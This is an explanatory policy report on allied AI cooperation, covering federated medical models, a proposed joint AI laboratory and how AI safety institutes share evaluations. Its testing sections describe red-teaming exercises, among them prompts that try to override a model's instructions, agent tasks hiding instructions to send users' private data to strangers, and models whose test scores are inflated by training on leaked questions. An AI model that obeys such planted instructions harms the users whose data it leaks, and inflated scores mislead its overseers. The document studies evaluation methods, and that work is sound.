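Two choices make this plan workable. First, the American partner is private, so it can sign the standard clauses that the NIH cannot. This matters because the server sends that partner a model trained partly on French records after every round. Second, the model predicts a response to treatment instead of generating new records or sequences, so the NIH's restrictions on generative models should not apply. The partners should get written confirmation of both points before they start.

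The contract needs a separate clause on withdrawal. If a French patient opts out before training begins, their records are easy to remove. After the first round, every copy of the model reflects the French data, and nobody can cleanly remove their influence. The clause could require the remaining partners to retrain without the departing partner's records and destroy the old version. With 4,200 patients, retraining might take hours or days, so this is realistic. The remaining partners still have to trust that the departing partner has deleted its copy.

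For a common cancer, with tens of thousands of patients in each country, the partners could train three separate national models and average their predictions. A country that left would take its model with it. In the brain tumour study, models from the four largest hospitals did about as well together as the full federated model, which suggests this approach could lose little accuracy. The approach would work badly for the rare cancer, because 800 patients may be too few to train a good national model.

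### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

A joint public laboratory would put researchers, computers and models from several countries into one organisation. The usual example is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. The American psychologist Gary Marcus suggested an equivalent for AI in 2017, and CLAIRE, a European network of AI researchers, has promoted the idea since 2018.

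The main argument is scale, and its strength depends on which models the laboratory would train. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* calculations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of words or word fragments in the training data. A model with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion fragments would need 4.2 × 10²² calculations. A thousand modern chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, would finish in 29 hours. A model with 700 billion parameters and 20 trillion fragments would take the same chips more than six years, or 100,000 chips 24 days.

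Many countries could therefore use existing national machines to train the smaller model, which is large enough for much medical and scientific work, but few could train the larger one alone. A joint laboratory makes most sense for allies who want a public alternative to the biggest commercial models. Koopman reports in *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* (2026) that concern is growing in Britain about its dependence on American technology, even as the two countries link their military AI offices.

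A treaty could also protect members better than the current agreements do, by giving each member a vote on who gets access, which GISAID's users never had, and by preventing any one government from suspending the work during a trade dispute. Staff could guard one well-funded site more carefully than a dozen universities could guard their own copies.

Cost is the most immediate objection. The US–Japan partnership plans $1 billion over five years, whereas companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the US–UK deal. Some of those companies later abandoned their pledges. The delay to the gigafactories shows how hard it already is for European governments to coordinate their budgets. Members would also argue over the site, the contracts and the share of computing time each deserved. The host country would control the laboratory's electricity and could search its buildings, unless the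 treaty prevented it.

CERN is a poor guide to securing a shared AI laboratory because its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. A laboratory that trained powerful models would probably have to keep the weights secret and vet its staff, and members would disagree about military use. If one insider stole the model, every member could lose control of it. Allies could avoid some of these disputes by sharing computers, as EuroHPC does, and letting each project decide who holds its model.

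A treaty organisation would not avoid data protection law either. The GDPR's transfer rules cover international organisations as well as foreign countries, so a French hospital might need a legal basis to send records to the laboratory even if the laboratory were in France. If the treaty also gave the laboratory immunity from national courts, patients would have trouble enforcing their rights, which is also one of the problems with sending data to the NIH. In July 2025, the Commission issued its first adequacy decision for an international organisation, the European Patent Organisation. A joint laboratory could seek the same status, but its members would first have to give it privacy rules and a complaints procedure that the Commission considered equivalent to the EU's.

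## Sharing tests and test results for AI among allies

Governments can compare what they know about an AI model without sharing the model or any data about their citizens. Since 2024, nine countries and the European Union have worked on this through a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Almost all of their joint exercises have used public tests and models already on the market, so they have learned a lot about testing methods but little about sharing secrets.

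### The network and its new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

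The network develops common ways to measure what models can do, but it has no power to approve a model or keep it off the market. Its members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by UK AISI, the British institute now called the AI Security Institute.

The network's guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside evaluators who run tests that software can grade. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and most questions about testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. A security agency would probably care most about these omitted topics. The members plan to work on agent testing next.

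### One model and three sets of scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024. Each gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the same school mathematics problems and reading test, which includes questions the passage does not answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the scores out of 100.

| Institute | Mathematics | Reading |
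|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gap in mathematics came from differences in the testers' software. The teams had set different limits on the model's answer length and used different code to extract the final number. They found this only by exchanging code and logs and reading the model's answers together.

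No such error explained the gap in reading scores. The American team had spent more time writing its instructions and told the model to reason step by step. Its score is a better guide to what the model can do at its best, while the other two scores may be closer to what a casual user would see. But if the three governments had agreed to investigate any model that scored 80 or more, only the Americans would have done so.

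The American team also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili.

### Safety in ten languages

In the second exercise, Singapore's institute tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the partners translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Each institute then judged the answers in languages its staff knew.

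On average, the human judges found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not reveal which model was which. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English, by at most about 10 to 15%. Privacy was an exception, with one model scoring about 14% lower in English than in its best other language.

A correctly translated prompt can test for something illegal in one country but harmless in another. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law and found that a prompt about copyright in *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything harmful, because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

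The exercise also tested whether an AI model could replace the human judges. The AI judge disagreed with the humans on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. It often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. The average gap between the two tested models was only 11.4 percentage points, so errors on this scale could reverse their ranking if most of them favoured one model.

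### Agents that leak, cheat and hack

The third exercise, published in July 2025, had two parts. In the first, Singapore's institute gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly fraudulent, while others were legitimate but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. A model passed if it refused the fraud or handled the legitimate task safely.

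In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the larger model passed 46% of the time on average and the smaller one 23%. These rates are hard to interpret because incompetence could make an agent fail a legitimate task, but could also help an agent pass. On tasks involving sensitive information, the smaller model did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team suspects that the model was worse at following the malicious instructions in Farsi, and expects it to become less safe as its Farsi improves.

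AI judges did worse here than in the second exercise. One disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%.

In the second part, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two public collections of hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle, and changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million word fragments, produced almost no extra solutions. The setting for output randomness mattered much more for one model, whose average score on the easier collection fell by 39% between the lowest and highest values. The report's closing recommendations attribute this weakness to the other model, which contradicts the report's detailed figures.

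The teams also found faults in the tests. One puzzle named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. An institute that looked only at the final score would have blamed the model.

These exercises showed that the partners could run common tests and explain many of their differences. This was easier than the Pan-Cancer project because the partners did not have to trust one another with a secret test or an unreleased model.

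### British and American tests before release

Britain and the United States have gone further by testing companies' models before release. They agreed in April 2024 to run at least one joint test, according to The Verge's *US and UK will work together to test AI models*. Later that year their institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release, as UK AISI reported in December.

Such tests depend on the companies' cooperation. On 5 May 2026 the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow tests before and after release, and developers may supply model versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Microsoft also works with the British institute,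 according to its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

It is unclear how much the companies' terms let the two institutes tell each other. A company can sign separate agreements with both institutes without permitting them to exchange results. It might accept that each institute will learn of a weakness in an unreleased model but still object to the institutes circulating the details.

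*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes rules for what the two institutes should pass to the wider network. They would share testing standards, software and definitions of an AI incident by default, and decide case by case on detailed methods and on results for released models. They would normally withhold results for unreleased models, access to those models, and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, although they might share these with one trusted ally.

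The main reason to delay sharing test results with other members is that a leak could lead companies to stop cooperating. This is persuasive while companies give access voluntarily, but the delay means other members would learn of a dangerous ability only after the public could use it.

### How a leaked test differs from a leaked health record

When sellers offered UK Biobank's data online, they harmed the participants, but the records remained as useful for research as before. A leaked AI test usually doesn't expose anyone's private information, but it can become useless to everyone who relies on it. Public text tends to end up in training data, so developers may accidentally train later models on the test's questions.

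Suppose a model can answer 50 of a test's 100 questions, and 30 typical questions leak. It could already answer about 15 of those. If it learns the other 15, its score rises to

50 + 30 × (1 − 0.5) = 65

The exact result depends on which questions leak, but it would usually be between 60 and 70. A better model that could answer 60 questions, and had not seen the leaked ones, would probably appear weaker.

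The first model still scores about 50% on the 70 questions that did not leak, so an owner who knows which questions leaked can still measure the model's ability. Because owners usually don't know, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government department that hosts the country's safety institute, recommends keeping part of every test secret. If a model does much better on the published part than on the secret part, it was probably trained on the published questions.

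The secret part of a test has to be fairly large. A score of 35 out of 70 on the secret questions is consistent with a true ability of roughly 39 to 61%, so a score of 65% on the published questions would look suspicious. If the score were 10 out of 20, true ability could be about 30 to 70%, and 65% on the published questions would not look suspicious. Another reason to withhold most of a test, according to ISED, is that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

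Some tests are also dangerous to disclose. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network may contain detailed correct answers. ISED recommends describing how the evaluators wrote and checked such a test, perhaps with harmless examples, and giving the contents only to vetted recipients who need them. This closely resembles controlled access to genomes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* describes a similar system that AI companies have drafted for biological tests, with one tier of information for the public, one for trusted experts and one that stays private.

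Privacy law is less of an obstacle to sharing tests than to sharing health records. Most test questions contain no personal data, so the European transfer rules that stopped the NIH's collaborations would rarely apply.

### Four ways to share a test

Each way of sharing a test resembles an arrangement from biomedicine, but only up to a point.

| Way of sharing | Nearest biomedical arrangement | Where the match breaks |
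|---|---|---|
| Send partners the questions | Central copying | A leaked record is still useful for research, but a leaked question loses its value |
| Let partners run the test on the owner's system | Data visiting | The owner has secret questions, and the partner may have a secret model |
| Exchange only results | Federated analysis | Hospitals contribute different patients, but institutes often test the same model |
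| Agree on methods | The common format that federated analysis needs | Methods have to change as models improve |

Sharing test questions lets partners check them for mistakes, such as a wrong file name in a hacking puzzle. But each additional partner that holds the questions could leak them, as with model weights, so sharing them suits old tests and harmless ones.

Running the test on the test owner's system keeps the questions in one place. This is simple for an open model, because the owner can download it, run the test and return a score. The output check is also easier than UK Biobank's, since only a single number has to leave the system.

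A closed model is much harder to test because both the test questions and the model's weights are secret. The developer may be able to see the questions if the test runs on its computers, while running the test on the institute's computers requires the institute to hold the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods are particularly poor at protecting the evaluators' secrets. Hospitals that admit visiting researchers have a simpler problem, since the researcher's software rarely needs protection.

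Exchanging only results exposes the least, but partners can't combine test scores the way hospitals with different patients combine their estimates to get a more precise one. The average of the three reading scores in the first exercise, 77.8, doesn't describe any of the three set-ups and is no more reliable than any single score. A score is useful to an ally only if it comes with the settings used to produce it.

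Test results are more valuable when each ally has its own secret test of the same ability. Three independent tests that all suggest a model can write a working cyberattack provide much stronger evidence than one test repeated three times. Separate tests also mean that a leak in one country ruins only one test. Thurnherr similarly warns that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture", with every institute relying on the same methods.

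Agreeing on methods carries the least risk, and it is what the network has done most. Its guide recommends that evaluators always grade answers the same way. It allows different instructions for different models if the aim is to find each one's best performance, because instructions that suit one model may make another look weaker than it is.

Allies would probably do best to agree on how to grade tests, keep secret questions within their own countries, and share scores along with the settings used to produce them. They could then send questions only to vetted staff who need to check a particular test.

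### Secrecy, access and changing mandates

Classification will probably keep some members of the network from seeing some tests. If a government uses intelligence to write a test about weapons, it may classify the questions and perhaps the results. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States already exchange intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, but the network's other six members do not belong to it. Genomic consortia rarely had this problem, because researchers needed approval, but not a security clearance, to see patients' records.

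Access to models is also unequal. An institute without an agreement with the developer may have to wait for a model's release and then test it through the same service as any customer. An institute with deeper access can examine the model's internal calculations or remove its safeguards, which allows a more accurate assessment but creates more opportunities for theft. Two competent institutes could reach different conclusions because only one had this deeper access. The other may then have to accept its ally's verdict without being able to check it.

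Governments can also change their institutes' purpose. CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements with companies to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the US AI Action Plan, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The United States helped run the first joint exercise, but the reports on the second and third do not list it among the participants. The third exercise did use American software for one of its collections of hacking puzzles.

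NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said in February that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that experts and policymakers at a meeting in Ottawa feared the United States was not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety. The remarks were anonymous, and CAISI had hosted the San Diego meeting only a few months earlier. Even so, allies would be unwise to rely on a test that only one member's institute can run, because a new government could withdraw it.

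### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and notes that others could still join. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

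The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, and recognised that the network could help make methods and results comparable. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold testing tools, protocols and results.

The standard format may prove more useful than the repository. The first joint exercise showed that a score can mislead without the settings used to produce it, and a good format would require evaluators to report them. A public repository is a reasonable place for methods and for results that reveal no weaknesses, but publishing a secret test there would ruin it. Much therefore depends on what counts as "non-sensitive", which the text does not define.

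The commitments on testing are weak. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and the text sets no common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacked force. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing and raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

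Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (Libnanews, 2026). On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

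The G20 includes the United States and China, which would fill the largest gaps in the Paris Call. It also includes Russia, and Britain would be very unlikely to give Russia a secret test of biological or cyber abilities. A compact could still commit all these governments to independent checks and to reporting serious incidents, while smaller groups of allies share the tests themselves.
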